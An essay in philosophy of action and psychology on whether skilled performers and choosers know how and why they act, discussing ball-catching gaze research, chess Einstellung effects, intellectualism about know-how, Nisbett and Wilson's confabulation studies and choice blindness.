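When the fielder runs to the ball, we need to explain what she did, how she did it, and what she later believed and said. Alvarez's distinction adds the motions of her limbs to this list.

Her belief about the run and her statement to her teammate may have quite different sources from the run itself. Keeling (2018) argues in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their own attitudes knowledgeably, by giving reasons. If so, a person may offer a reason because she thinks she ought to have one, and the wording of her answer may not reveal this. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) compared the reasons people gave for choices they had made with the reasons they gave for choices the experimenters had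 secretly switched, and found very few differences.

The table gives an example of each kind of question about the fielder, an answer that would fit it, and a finding that would count against that answer.

| Thing to explain | Question | Kind of answer that fits | Evidence that would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Why did she run to the fence? | Her reason: the ball was coming down there, and she wanted to catch it | She runs to the same place when the ball is going elsewhere, or keeps running after she hears that play has stopped |
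| Movement | Why did her arm rise when it did? | The nerve signals and muscle contractions that raised it | Recordings show that her arm began to rise before the muscles in question contracted |
| Manner | Why did she run along a curve and slow down halfway? | What she was responding to as she ran, such as the way the ball moved across her view | Experimenters change what she sees of the ball, and her path stays the same |
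| Belief | Why does she think that she saw the landing place first? | A memory of the run, or something coaches taught her | For memory, her eyes were never on the landing place; for coaching, nobody ever taught her this |
| Utterance | Why did she say so to her teammate? | Her belief, together with her reason for speaking | She tells someone else, in confidence, that she has no idea how she did it |

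Evidence about one row may be irrelevant to another. If the fielder is plainly sincere, that supports the claim that she said what she believed, but it is not evidence of what guided her running.

Separating the questions removes some of the conflict between Dennett, Dreyfus and McDowell. Dennett's method is suited to finding out what she believes about her run. Dreyfus is mostly concerned with how she ran, and McDowell with what she was doing and why. Each could be right about his own question, as long as he doesn't claim to have answered the others too.

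But people can also disagree about a single row. In *The Things We Do and Why We Do Them*, Sandis (2012) urges philosophers and psychologists to stop asking whether the explanation of action is causal and to look instead at the many things it might explain. The driver's case shows that this advice isn't enough, because even when everyone agrees that the question is why he raised his arm, there are two rival answers, and only one is true.

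There is also a question of which row should come first, because some rows depend on others. Dennett has a good case about the order in which researchers collect evidence, since what people say is often the first evidence they have. But the action comes before the movement in one respect, because a physiologist studying a throw has to know what the player was doing to tell when the throw begins and which movements belong to it.

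Researchers also have to establish what an agent did, and how, before they can tell whether her report is true. To find out whether the fielder remembers her run or is repeating what a coach told her, they have to learn how she ran by some means other than asking her. They don't need her report in the same way to explain the run, because they could study it even if she had never said or thought anything about how she did it.

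## Whether skilled performers know what they are doing

Psychologists have measured how fielders reach the ball, and most of the catchers they asked described the method incorrectly.

### How a fielder reaches the ball

Suppose the ball is coming straight towards the fielder, so that she only has to run forwards or backwards. Her angle of gaze is the angle between her line of sight to the ball and the horizontal. The tangent of this angle is the ball's height above her eyes divided by its horizontal distance from her.

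To keep the algebra short, we ignore air resistance and assume that the ball starts at her eye level. It leaves the bat with horizontal speed v and upward speed u, and gravity pulls it down with acceleration g.

1. After t seconds the ball's height is ut − gt²/2.
2. The ball returns to eye level after T seconds, where T = 2u/g. Putting gT/2 in place of u turns the height into (gt/2)(T − t).
3. If the fielder is standing where the ball will come down, its horizontal distance from her is v(T − t), because it still has T − t seconds to travel.
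4. Dividing the height by the distance cancels T − t and leaves gt/2v.

For a fielder in the right place, then, the tangent grows in proportion to time, even while the ball is falling. The ball is losing height but also getting nearer, so she has to keep raising her eyes to follow it.

In this example, the ball has horizontal and vertical speeds of 20 metres per second when it is hit, and g is rounded to 10 metres per second squared. The ball stays in the air for four seconds and comes down 80 metres from the batter. The table compares a fielder standing there with one ten metres too far back and one ten metres too far forward.

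| Seconds after the hit | Ball's height | Tangent at 80 m (right place) | Tangent at 90 m (too far back) | Tangent at 70 m (too far forward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 m | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 20 m | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 15 m | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 m | 1.00 as it arrives | 0 | Ball has passed overhead |

For the fielder in the right place, the tangent of the angle of her gaze rises by 0.25 every second. The angle reaches 14 degrees after one second, then 27, 37 and 45, so it rises more and more slowly. For the fielder too far back, the tangent rises more slowly each second and then falls, while for the one too far forward it rises faster and faster.

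The physicist Seville Chapman published the result in 1968. McLeod and Dienes write that the tangent has zero acceleration if and only if the fielder is standing where the ball will land.

A fielder who starts in the wrong place can use the same signal to correct herself. If the rise is slowing down, she should run forwards, and if it is speeding up, she should run back. The fielder at 90 metres could run forwards at 2.5 metres per second. Her tangent would then rise by a steady 0.22 per second, and she would reach the landing place in four seconds.

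This works because the ball's height above her eyes shrinks to zero as it comes down to eye level, but the tangent stays well above zero if she has kept it rising steadily. Both can be true only if the horizontal distance between her and the ball shrinks to zero too, so the ball must have reached her. This part of the reasoning doesn't depend on the shape of the flight, so it also applies to real balls, which air resistance slows down.

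*How to catch a cricket ball* (Dienes and McLeod, 1993) showed that people running to catch a ball keep the tangent of their gaze's angle of elevation rising at a constant rate. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) reports that this theory accounts for 99% of the variance in the data and has no rival for balls that come straight at the catcher. Researchers have proposed more than one theory for balls that also require a sideways run.

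If the theory is right, the fielder's statement that she saw where the ball would land and ran there is false, at least for a ball hit straight towards her. Keeping the tangent steady brings her to the landing place without telling her in advance where it is. Films of fielders support this, because they usually arrive at the same moment as the ball. Someone who knew where it was going could get there early and wait. (Fielders do sometimes wait for a ball, but the theory allows for this when they started at the right depth and had only to move sideways.)

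### What catchers say about their gaze

The angle of gaze is a good thing to ask catchers about because people can ordinarily tell whether they are looking up or down. Catchers can also easily say that their eyes went up, while a cyclist may have no words for how she balances.

In their first experiment, Reed and his colleagues asked 18 people, all of whom considered themselves better than average at ball games, to imagine catching a ball thrown from 20 metres away and to say how they would know whether to stay put, go forwards or go back. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student who was trying to work out the answer from first principles, and his theory of how people use the angle was wrong.

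The others either credited "experience", but could not say what it had taught them, or said that they watched for the highest point of the flight. They thought they were in the right place if the ball peaked halfway between them and the thrower. But fielders set off in the correct direction before the ball has peaked. Nothing in the catcher's view marks the peak, since her gaze keeps rising smoothly through it. Air resistance also makes the two halves of the flight unequal, so the peak is not at the midpoint.

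The people in this experiment may not have thought of the angle of gaze, so in the second experiment the researchers explained it to 24 students, using examples such as a rocket going up and a parachutist coming down. They then asked the students how the angle would change as they watched balls that fell short, flew overhead, or came to them at knee height, at eye level or high above the head. Judges scored each description as right, partly right or wrong.

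Average accuracy was as high as 98%, but only 28% for the ball at eye level. Most students thought their eyes would go up and then down. Students were as confident about this ball as about the others, and those who played for their university or region did no better than those who rarely played. Agreement among the three judges was low, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the gap between the eye-level ball and the rest is too large for this disagreement to explain.

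Even the good scores may not show that people knew what their eyes do. Reed and colleagues suggest that the students imagined the flight from the side and assumed that their gaze would rise and fall with the ball. That assumption gives the right answer for a ball that drops short, but the wrong one for a ball that arrives at eye level, because the gaze keeps rising while the ball falls.

In the third experiment, nine students caught balls from eight metres away while a camera recorded the angle. The researchers told them to think about how their gaze was changing and, after each throw, to choose from seven descriptions. For the catch closest to eye level, only one student chose the correct description, "up at a decreasing rate". Six chose "up and then remaining constant", and two said their gaze had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

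"Up and then remaining constant" isn't far wrong, since the rise does slow down, and perhaps the six students could not detect it near the end. Reed and colleagues answer that catchers in an earlier experiment had controlled their running by the same signal at angles above 50 degrees, well beyond the 35 degrees or so in this one. That shows that people's movements respond to the change, but they may still be unable to notice it. The two students who reported a drop are harder to excuse, because their eyes had been going up throughout. But the experiment had too few participants to show how common such errors are.

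Whatever the exact numbers, the false belief can't have guided the catch. Someone who ran so that her gaze rose and then fell would never catch the ball, and these people caught it. As with Shakey, the statement and the performance have different explanations. A catcher may have concluded that her gaze fell from seeing many flights from the side, or from reasoning that eyes following a falling ball must fall. But she caught the ball by running so that her gaze changed in a way she denies.

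She may still have been right about other parts of the experience. Reed and colleagues say that people who know how to catch get an immediate feeling that they should run forwards or backwards. This is very close to what Dreyfus and Kelly call a solicitation. A fielder who says "I just felt I had to go back" may be describing the feeling correctly, even if she doesn't know what produced it.

### Watching the ball onto the bat

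Coaches have long told batters to keep their eye on the ball, and some leading players say they watch it all the way to the bat. Researchers doubted this for years. A 1984 paper by Terry Bahill and Tom LaRitz asked why batters can't keep their eyes on the ball, and found that a major league baseball player could follow a ball moving along a string for longer than less skilled players could. In 2000, Michael Land and Peter McLeod recorded the eye movements of three cricketers as they faced a bowling machine. The cricketers watched the ball briefly after its release, then looked ahead to where it would bounce, and the better batters looked ahead earlier. They all lost sight of the ball near the end of its flight.

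Both studies used simplified tasks, and none of the cricketers was among the best in the world. Mann, Spratford and Abernethy (2013), in *The Head Tracks and Gaze Predicts*, tested two of the world's best batters, who had each played more than 70 test matches for Australia, and two good club players. All four faced balls travelling at 120 kilometres per hour from a machine hidden behind a life-size film of a bowler.

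Cricketers call a delivery "full", "good length" or "short" according to how close to the batter it bounces. The elite batters were looking towards the bat as it met the ball in 80% of full deliveries, 100% of good-length ones and 90% of short ones. The club batters did so in 0%, 13% and 70%, respectively.

So the elite players' claim is at least partly true, and the scientists who thought it impossible had generalised from weaker players. But "watching the ball onto the bat" suggests that a batter's eyes follow the ball all the way, and on good and short deliveries these batters' eyes jumped ahead of it twice, first to where it would bounce and then to where they would hit it. According to SABR's *Do Baseball Batters Keep Their Eye on the Ball?*, vision blurs during such jumps. The batters' heads did follow the ball. Mann and colleagues compare this to a miner's torch, because a lamp on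 an elite batter's forehead would have stayed on the ball until it was very close to the bat.

Justin Langer, a former Australian batter, told the researchers that he sees markings on the ball as it hits the bat. The experiment does not show whether he does. The camera took a picture every 40 milliseconds, during which the ball travelled about 1.3 metres, so the researchers judged only whether gaze was within about four degrees of the bat. They also studied only four people. *Visual strategies underpinning the development of visual-motor expertise when hitting a ball* notes that much of what researchers know about batters' eyes comes from case studies or simplified tasks.

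The same sentence could therefore be roughly true when an international player says it and false when a club player does. The club player may have learned it from a coach and would probably sound just as sure.

### Describing a putt

Dreyfus thought that experts do worse when they attend to what they are doing, and his example was Knoblauch's throws. *Overthinking and motor skills*, in The University Record, describes an experiment in which Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (2008) tested a related idea on 80 golfers. The golfers practised an unfamiliar putt until they had holed it three times in a row. For the next five minutes, half of them described their putting from memory in as much detail as they could, while the rest did an unrelated verbal task. Then they all tried to hole three in a row again.

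More skilled golfers who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts as those who had not. Describing it made no significant difference for less skilled golfers.

This experiment measured how well people putted, not whether their descriptions were true. An accurate description might impair putting as much as a false one. The golfers also talked between putts, so the result doesn't show what happens when a player monitors herself during a stroke. Flegal and Anderson suggest that putting a movement into words strengthens a kind of memory that competes with the kind the movement depends on.

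The result may not hold for top players, since the better golfers in the study were only of intermediate skill. Anderson says in the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* that professionals with a lot of practice at talking about their skill might be less vulnerable. Research on other kinds of memory suggests this too, since people used to describing what they perceive don't seem to suffer from doing so.

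Skilled golfers still seem to think about what they are doing. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, more-skilled and less-skilled golfers spoke their thoughts aloud while they putted. Both groups voiced more thoughts on harder putts, and they didn't differ significantly in how many concerned the mechanics of their movements. The paper concludes that golfers improve by developing more refined ways of planning and analysing a putt. This is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's account of the expert, although a golfer has much more time to plan than a fielder under a high ball.

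### Looking for a better move

Dreyfus took some of his favourite evidence from chess. He and his brother Stuart asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers concluded that he could play well while the analytical part of his mind was busy with sums.

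In *Intuitions Without Concepts Lose the Game* (2011), Barbara Montero and C. D. A. Evans reply that speed doesn't make a chess move mindless. A strong player who moves almost at once still sees the board in chess terms, such as a weak pawn or an exposed king, and these can be her reasons for the move. The Kaplan games don't rule this out, because Kaplan was the stronger player and might have won even while playing worse than usual. Adding small numbers may also leave a practised player with enough attention to notice an exposed king.

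A later experiment shows how experts can be wrong about their own thinking even when they have plenty of time. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position with two winning lines and asked for the shorter one. The longer line was a "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, in which the losing king is hemmed in by its own pieces. The shorter line took three moves but was less familiar. Every player soon found the smothered mate and said he was looking for something quicker.

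The players kept looking mostly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and none of them found the shorter line. When the researchers gave a similar group the same position with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone in that group found the shorter line.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet also give results for players of different strengths in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. When the smothered mate was available, half of the international masters found the shorter line, compared with only 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters, the weakest group. When it was not available, every player found the shorter line. The familiar mate lowered their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker.

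People can look at one square while thinking about another, so eye movements alone wouldn't prove that the players were still thinking about the smothered mate. Their failure to find a line well within their ability makes it much more likely that they were. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found similar evidence from eye movements in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, but when the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere.

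"I'm looking for a shorter mate" was probably true as a statement of what the player was trying to do. If someone had shown him where his eyes were going, he would have stood by the statement and made himself look at the rest of the board. By Anscombe's test, his mistake was in what he did. But if he had said afterwards "I went through the alternatives carefully", that would have been an incorrect record of his search.

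### Knowing how without believing

These mistakes are a problem for intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is knowing the truth that some way is a way to do it. According to a review of Jason Stanley's book *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stanley thinks this truth must be about oneself. The fielder must know, of some way of catching, that it is a way for her to catch, not just that it works for other people.

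*Doing without believing (2016)*, by Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson, uses what they call "no-belief cases" against this view. Applied to a catcher, their argument runs as follows:

1. According to intellectualism, knowing how to catch is knowing, of some way of catching, that it is a way for one to catch.
2. Knowing something entails believing it.
3. So if intellectualism is true, a person who knows how to catch believes that the way she catches is a way for her to catch.
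4. The catcher knows how to catch, and she does it by keeping her gaze rising.
5. She doesn't believe that keeping her gaze rising is a way for her to catch. She thinks her gaze has to come down with the ball.
6. So intellectualism is false.

The step to the third line is open to challenge. Intellectualism requires only that there be some method she knows is a way to catch, and it needn't be the one psychologists describe. She knows, for example, that one way to catch is to keep her eye on the ball and move to meet it. But a beginner who has heard this from a coach knows it too, and still drops the ball. If knowing how consists only of this, it doesn't distinguish someone who can catch from someone who has merely been told what to do.

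An intellectualist can instead deny the fifth line and say that the catcher has an implicit belief that conflicts with what she says. She runs exactly as she would if she believed that her gaze should keep rising. Brownstein and Michaelson accept that there may be good reasons to attribute implicit beliefs in other cases, but doubt that those reasons apply here.

Their doubt seems justified. The man who walked out of the door had a belief about the floor partly because he would have said "of course" if anyone had asked, but the catcher, when asked, says the opposite of what she is supposed to believe. Beliefs also combine, so someone who believes that the shop shuts at six and learns that it is half past six will conclude that it is shut. But a catcher who controls her running by her gaze can't use what guides her to answer a simple question about her gaze, even straight after a catch.

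Reed and colleagues think the rule is stored in the strengths of connections between nerve cells, where it can control running but can't combine freely with other thoughts. They mention an artificial neural network that learned to reach falling balls by the same method. Its designers kept the versions that came closest to the ball and mixed their structures to make new ones. After about 50 rounds, the network "ran" so that its angle of gaze rose at a decreasing rate, and we don't need to suppose that it had a belief about angles to explain this. Reed and colleagues still call what catchers have "knowledge", so they would presumably reject the second line of the argument, at least for knowledge of this kind.

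An intellectualist can best reply that the catcher knows the truth in a different form. As she runs, she can think "this is how I do it", where "this" refers to the way she is running. Since she is keeping her gaze rising, her thought is about that way of catching, although she wouldn't recognise it from a psychologist's description. Similarly, someone who doesn't realise that the man in the corner is the mayor can believe that the man in the corner is drunk and deny that the mayor is. Anscombe's man, too, knew that he was sawing a plank but not that he was sawing oak.

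This reply makes intellectualism consistent with the experiments, but it also makes the catcher's knowledge much less informative than "knowing a truth about how to catch" suggests. "This is how I do it" would be true of almost any method she used. It doesn't explain why she sped up when she did, and to find that out we still have to measure her gaze.

*A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* (2020) argues that intellectualism is implausible on neurological and psychological grounds. It cites a theory on which a skilled person needs to specify an action only at the highest level, such as driving home. The component actions are largely automatic, except where she has to choose. The theory also helps explain why a distracted driver ends up at his office when he should have gone elsewhere.

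Intellectualists usually say that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it, as a retired gymnast might. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, argues that intellectualism fails to explain the cases that are supposed to show this. Intellectualists can still keep their main claim if they accept that knowing how requires ability, but they would then need to explain how the catcher's knowledge that "this is how I do it" relates to her ability to do it.

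Juan Pablo Bermúdez argues in *Do We Reflect While Performing Skillful Actions?* (2017) that expert confabulation supports neither intellectualism nor Dreyfus. On his account, automatic processes control the details of a skilled performance, but the performer has to keep her intention active and let it direct her attention throughout. If so, we should expect experts to report inaccurately on details they don't attend to. Their mistakes wouldn't show that they acted without thought, because their attention may have been on something else that the performance needed.

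This fits the catcher well. She has to keep watching the ball and trying to catch it, but she doesn't need to notice the angle of her eyes to do either. It fits the chess players less well, because where they looked was part of the search they were trying to carry out. They said they were trying to find a shorter mate, yet that intention did not direct their attention.

### What a mistaken performer can still know

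Reed and colleagues conclude that people can be aware of the goal of an action without being aware of how they control it. As further evidence, they cite some patients with brain damage who use visual information to make precise movements but can't report having it, and healthy people who make tea without noticing how their eyes guide each step.

The catching experiments illustrate this, though they weren't designed to. The nine students knew that they were supposed to catch the ball, in front of their faces if possible, and they moved up to a metre to do it. If someone had stopped one of them mid-step and asked what she was doing and why, she could have said that she was catching the ball for an experiment. Being wrong about her gaze would not have made that answer false, since she can know what she is doing under one description and not under another.

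People can therefore be wrong about how they do something and still know what they are doing and why. The experiments don't show that skilled people always know this. Larry Bird sometimes noticed his passes only after he had made them, and none of these studies tested whether the performers' actual reasons matched the reasons they would have given.

A mistake about how someone does something can also be a mistake about what they are doing, as with the player who means to keep her elbow high. One of the international batters who spoke to Mann's team said he tries to watch the ball come out from under his bat. If his eyes are elsewhere when he hits it, he has failed to do something he meant to do, even if the ball goes to the boundary. A fielder who has never thought about her gaze can't fail in this way.

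## Whether people know why they acted

The catchers who misdescribed their gaze could still have said why they were running. People seem more likely to know their reasons than the angle of their eyes, because they took those reasons into account when they acted. But in several well-known experiments, people confidently gave reasons that the experimenters had good grounds to doubt.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

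Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by, under the guise of a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People favoured the right-hand side of the table, choosing the pair at the far right almost four times as often as the pair at the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it, and most looked worried by the question.

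The psychologists found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices through the smell of the clothes. They weren't sure what caused it, but suggested that shoppers are used to looking at everything before choosing, which favours whatever they see last.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Word pairs like this doubled the frequency of the intended answers (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

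People also credited influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact.

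Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in these studies. The shoppers may have known that position affected them and denied it to avoid looking foolish. The students may have been right that something else about Tide mattered more than the word pair. The psychologists had also deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them. But most of the things they had expected to influence people had no effect, and their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' own reports.

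### What an onlooker would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people don't remember what influenced them, they base their answers on general theories about what causes what. If someone says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't at this one.

If so, an onlooker with the same general theories should give the same answers without having been there. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details in the file, including whether it described her as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant in four respects and then said how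 much each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers, who never saw the file, estimated how much such details would influence them, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

The table shows how closely the readers' average reports matched the observers' guesses and the true effects. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

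| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers agreed with the observers about all four judgements, but they were accurate only about intelligence, where our culture is fairly clear about what should count. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence (0.98), although they had read nothing about the applicant.

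From this and other evidence, Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions. People often can't report accurately how particular things affected their judgements and choices. When they try, they may apply a general theory of what causes such responses instead of remembering what went on in their minds. And when they are right, this is due to "the incidentally correct employment of a priori causal theories". On this view, people can be right about why they did something, but they usually reach the answer in a way that a stranger could have too.

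The third conclusion goes beyond the evidence. If observers can guess what a person will say, she may have worked it out as they did, but she may also have remembered it. In Nisbett and Wilson's own example, a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks away, and the man correctly says that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow. Anyone could have guessed that, but it doesn't follow that he had to guess. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This is a sensible rule about what an accurate report proves, but a report that fails it could still come from memory.

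Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also argued that the comparison with observers was confounded. They added that the review of earlier research was selective and the data could reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. Critics who reanalysed the job applicant study concluded that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

Another problem is that the study measured influence as an average across readers. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody could measure what had influenced any one of them. If a reader was unusually put off by the spilled coffee and said so, her report was accurate, but it would have counted as an error to the extent that it differed from the average effect.

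Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know things about themselves that observers don't, such as what they are paying attention to, what they are planning and whether they are pursuing a particular intention. "I was trying to catch the ball" is a statement of intention, so the stocking study is only weak evidence against it. The study is stronger evidence against statements about what made someone like, rate or pick one thing rather than another.

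### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In the stockings study, nobody can say which shoppers would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that particular people gave reasons that could not be right. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. He then handed them a photograph and, on some trials, asked them to explain their choice while they looked at it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had rejected.

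People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including every sign of detection, even those that emerged in later interviews, the total was no more than 26%. According to the University of Central Florida's *Thinking and Intelligence*, most people who noticed a switch thought it was a technical error rather than part of the experiment.

People missed the switch as often when the two women looked quite different as when they looked alike. They noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose than when they had two or five seconds, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% of the switches as they happened. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness".

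Most people explained a choice they had not made as readily as one they had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found no difference between the two kinds in emotion, detail or certainty. People were no more likely to be lost for words after a switch, and they questioned their own motives in only 5% of their explanations.

Some explanations mentioned features that only the second face had. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with someone who points to a blonde woman, receives the photograph of a dark-haired one, and gives the dark hair as the reason for the choice.

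She chose a different face, so there was no choice of this one for the dark hair to explain. We can still explain why she believes she chose this face and why she says the hair was the reason. The explanation might mention the photograph in her hand, the experimenter's question, and her assumption that she must have had a reason. Keeling's suggestion that people confabulate because they feel they ought to be able to explain themselves could also help.

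We can still ask why she pointed to the blonde woman. Sandis suggests that people in these experiments may have had no reason for their choice and just presumed that they must have had one. That is plausible for faces, since people can find a face attractive without being drawn to any feature they could name. By Anscombe's test, "no particular reason" would have been an acceptable answer.

Other explanations matched only the original face. One man praised the woman's smile, although the woman in the photograph he was holding looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call this an unquestionable case of truthful report. But it shows only that he remembered the face he had chosen, and the smile might not have been why he chose it. Most people would expect a smile to make a face attractive, so Nisbett and Wilson could say that he had applied a general theory to the face he remembered.

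The researchers also raise the more radical possibility that people make up their explanations of real choices too, since they explain choices they never made so naturally. Johansson et al. compared the two sets of explanations by counting words and by latent semantic analysis, a statistical method for comparing the meanings of texts, and found little difference. But similar explanations can have different sources. Someone who has visited a cathedral and someone who has only read the guidebook may describe it in the same words. Sandis considers it a fallacy to assume that whatever explains errors must also explain ordinary cases. The similarity does show that a listener can't rely on confidence or detail to tell a true explanation from a false one.

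Choice blindness occurs with tastes as well as photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked them to sample their choice again and explain it. People noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, report that earlier studies consistently found that only 20% to 35% of participants detected the manipulation.

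### Thinking aloud and answering "why?"

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that whether researchers should ask people about their own thinking depends on what they ask and when. A psychologist who records what people say needs a theory of how they come to say it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs some theory of how a balance works.

Their theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the information that a person is attending to at a given moment. If researchers ask her to think aloud while she works on a problem, she can usually put this information into words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of difficulty:

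- At Level 1, the information is already in words and she only has to voice it, as when someone counts under her breath and then starts counting aloud.
- At Level 2, she has to translate it into words first, as when she describes a shape that she is picturing.
- At Level 3, she has to do something more, such as picking out information of a particular kind or working out an answer. Drivers do this when researchers ask them to call out every hazard they see, and so do people who have to give reasons that they wouldn't otherwise have thought about.

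After reviewing the experiments, Ericsson and Simon concluded that thinking aloud changes people's thinking only when the instructions make them report information they would not otherwise have attended to. So someone who says whatever passes through her mind while solving a puzzle should solve it in much the same way as she would in silence. The golfers who putted worse after describing their strokes in as much detail as they could don't contradict this, because skilled golfers may not normally attend to most of those details.

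Answering "why?" afterwards is less reliable for two reasons. First, people forget. After a long series of similar tasks, they remember little about any one of them, and they may have done the later ones almost automatically. Second, they may never have attended to what the researcher wants to know, in which case they can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think this explains the inaccurate reports that other researchers had found.

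The wording of the question also matters. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. A person can say "yes" because the method sounds sensible. If she immediately names two goals that fit the problem and the rest of what she did, her answer is harder to explain unless she remembers them.

The shoppers gave their reasons as soon as they had chosen their stockings, so forgetting can't explain much about their answers. More likely, they never attended to position as something that might affect them, so they had no memory of its influence to report. Thinking aloud would not have helped them notice its influence. But if a shopper had murmured "this one looks sheerer" before she chose, we would know that she hadn't made up her reason in response to the interviewer's question.

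Ericsson and Simon therefore disagree with Nisbett and Wilson less than their papers might suggest. They accept that the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concede that they never tried interrupting people in the middle of a choice, or telling them beforehand to pay attention to their thoughts. The two pairs still disagree about how often, in everyday life, people who say why they did something are remembering the reason rather than working it out.

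### A cause behind the reason

Sandis compares the shoppers to Professor Moody, whose mood made a reference in an essay seem pedestrian. The position of a pair of stockings may have made it look smoother, but smoothness could still have been the shopper's reason for choosing it. Sandis thinks she may have given her real reason, even though what she said about the stockings was made up.

Sandis interprets a study by the Color Research Institute, an American market-research firm, in the same way. The firm gave housewives the same detergent in three differently coloured boxes to try for a few weeks. The women said that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, that the one in the mostly blue box left clothes looking dirty, and that the one in the box with a mixture of colours was wonderful. Nobody would choose a detergent for delicate clothes because the box was a nice colour. According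 to Sandis, the colour led the women to believe that one detergent worked better than the others, and this belief gave them their reason for preferring it.

In a related argument about the stockings, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) says that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and then blame people for not observing the causes. A shopper who compares the stockings and finds one pair smoother may know that she did this but not why that pair seemed smoother.

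Both arguments show that the shoppers could have been right about their reasons, but not that they were, because Nisbett and Wilson didn't find out what people thought of each pair before they chose. Sandis goes too far when he says the data confirm that packaging and position affect choices by changing what people believe about the products. A critic who reviewed his 2012 book in Times Higher Education wished he had said more about how different explanations of an action constrain each other. This matters for the stockings because, if position and smoothness both appear in the explanation, we need to know how they are connected.

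### When a hidden cause defeats a stated reason

Suppose a shopper picks the pair on the far right and says that she chose it because it was smoother. If its position made the pair seem smoother, and she chose it for that, then smoothness was her reason and position explains why she had it. But she may have thought of smoothness only when the interviewer asked her why, as Moody might think of his complaint only when he has to write a comment. In that case her explanation is wrong, because smoothness had nothing to do with her choice. She could use the same words in both cases, and the percentages for each position could also be the same.

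To find out which is true, researchers could keep the hidden cause but remove the reason, for example by putting a noticeably rougher pair on the far right. If people who want smooth stockings then choose another pair, that is good evidence that smoothness guides their choices. If they choose the pair on the right as often as before, but praise it for being hard-wearing, they are probably choosing first and finding reasons afterwards. Researchers could also ask people to rate each pair for smoothness before choosing. If people who found no difference still tend to take the pair on the right, position is affecting them in some way other than by making that pair seem smoother.

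Sandis discusses a real case in which the reasons fail this test. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's team told people stories in which someone breaks a taboo without harming anyone, and asked whether it was wrong. People offered one reason after another. When the interviewer showed that a reason was irrelevant, they dropped it but rarely changed their minds. One person said there was no way he could change his mind, but he didn't know how to show what he was feeling. Sandis agrees that these reasons were idle, and concludes from the case that people can hold a belief for no reason at all.

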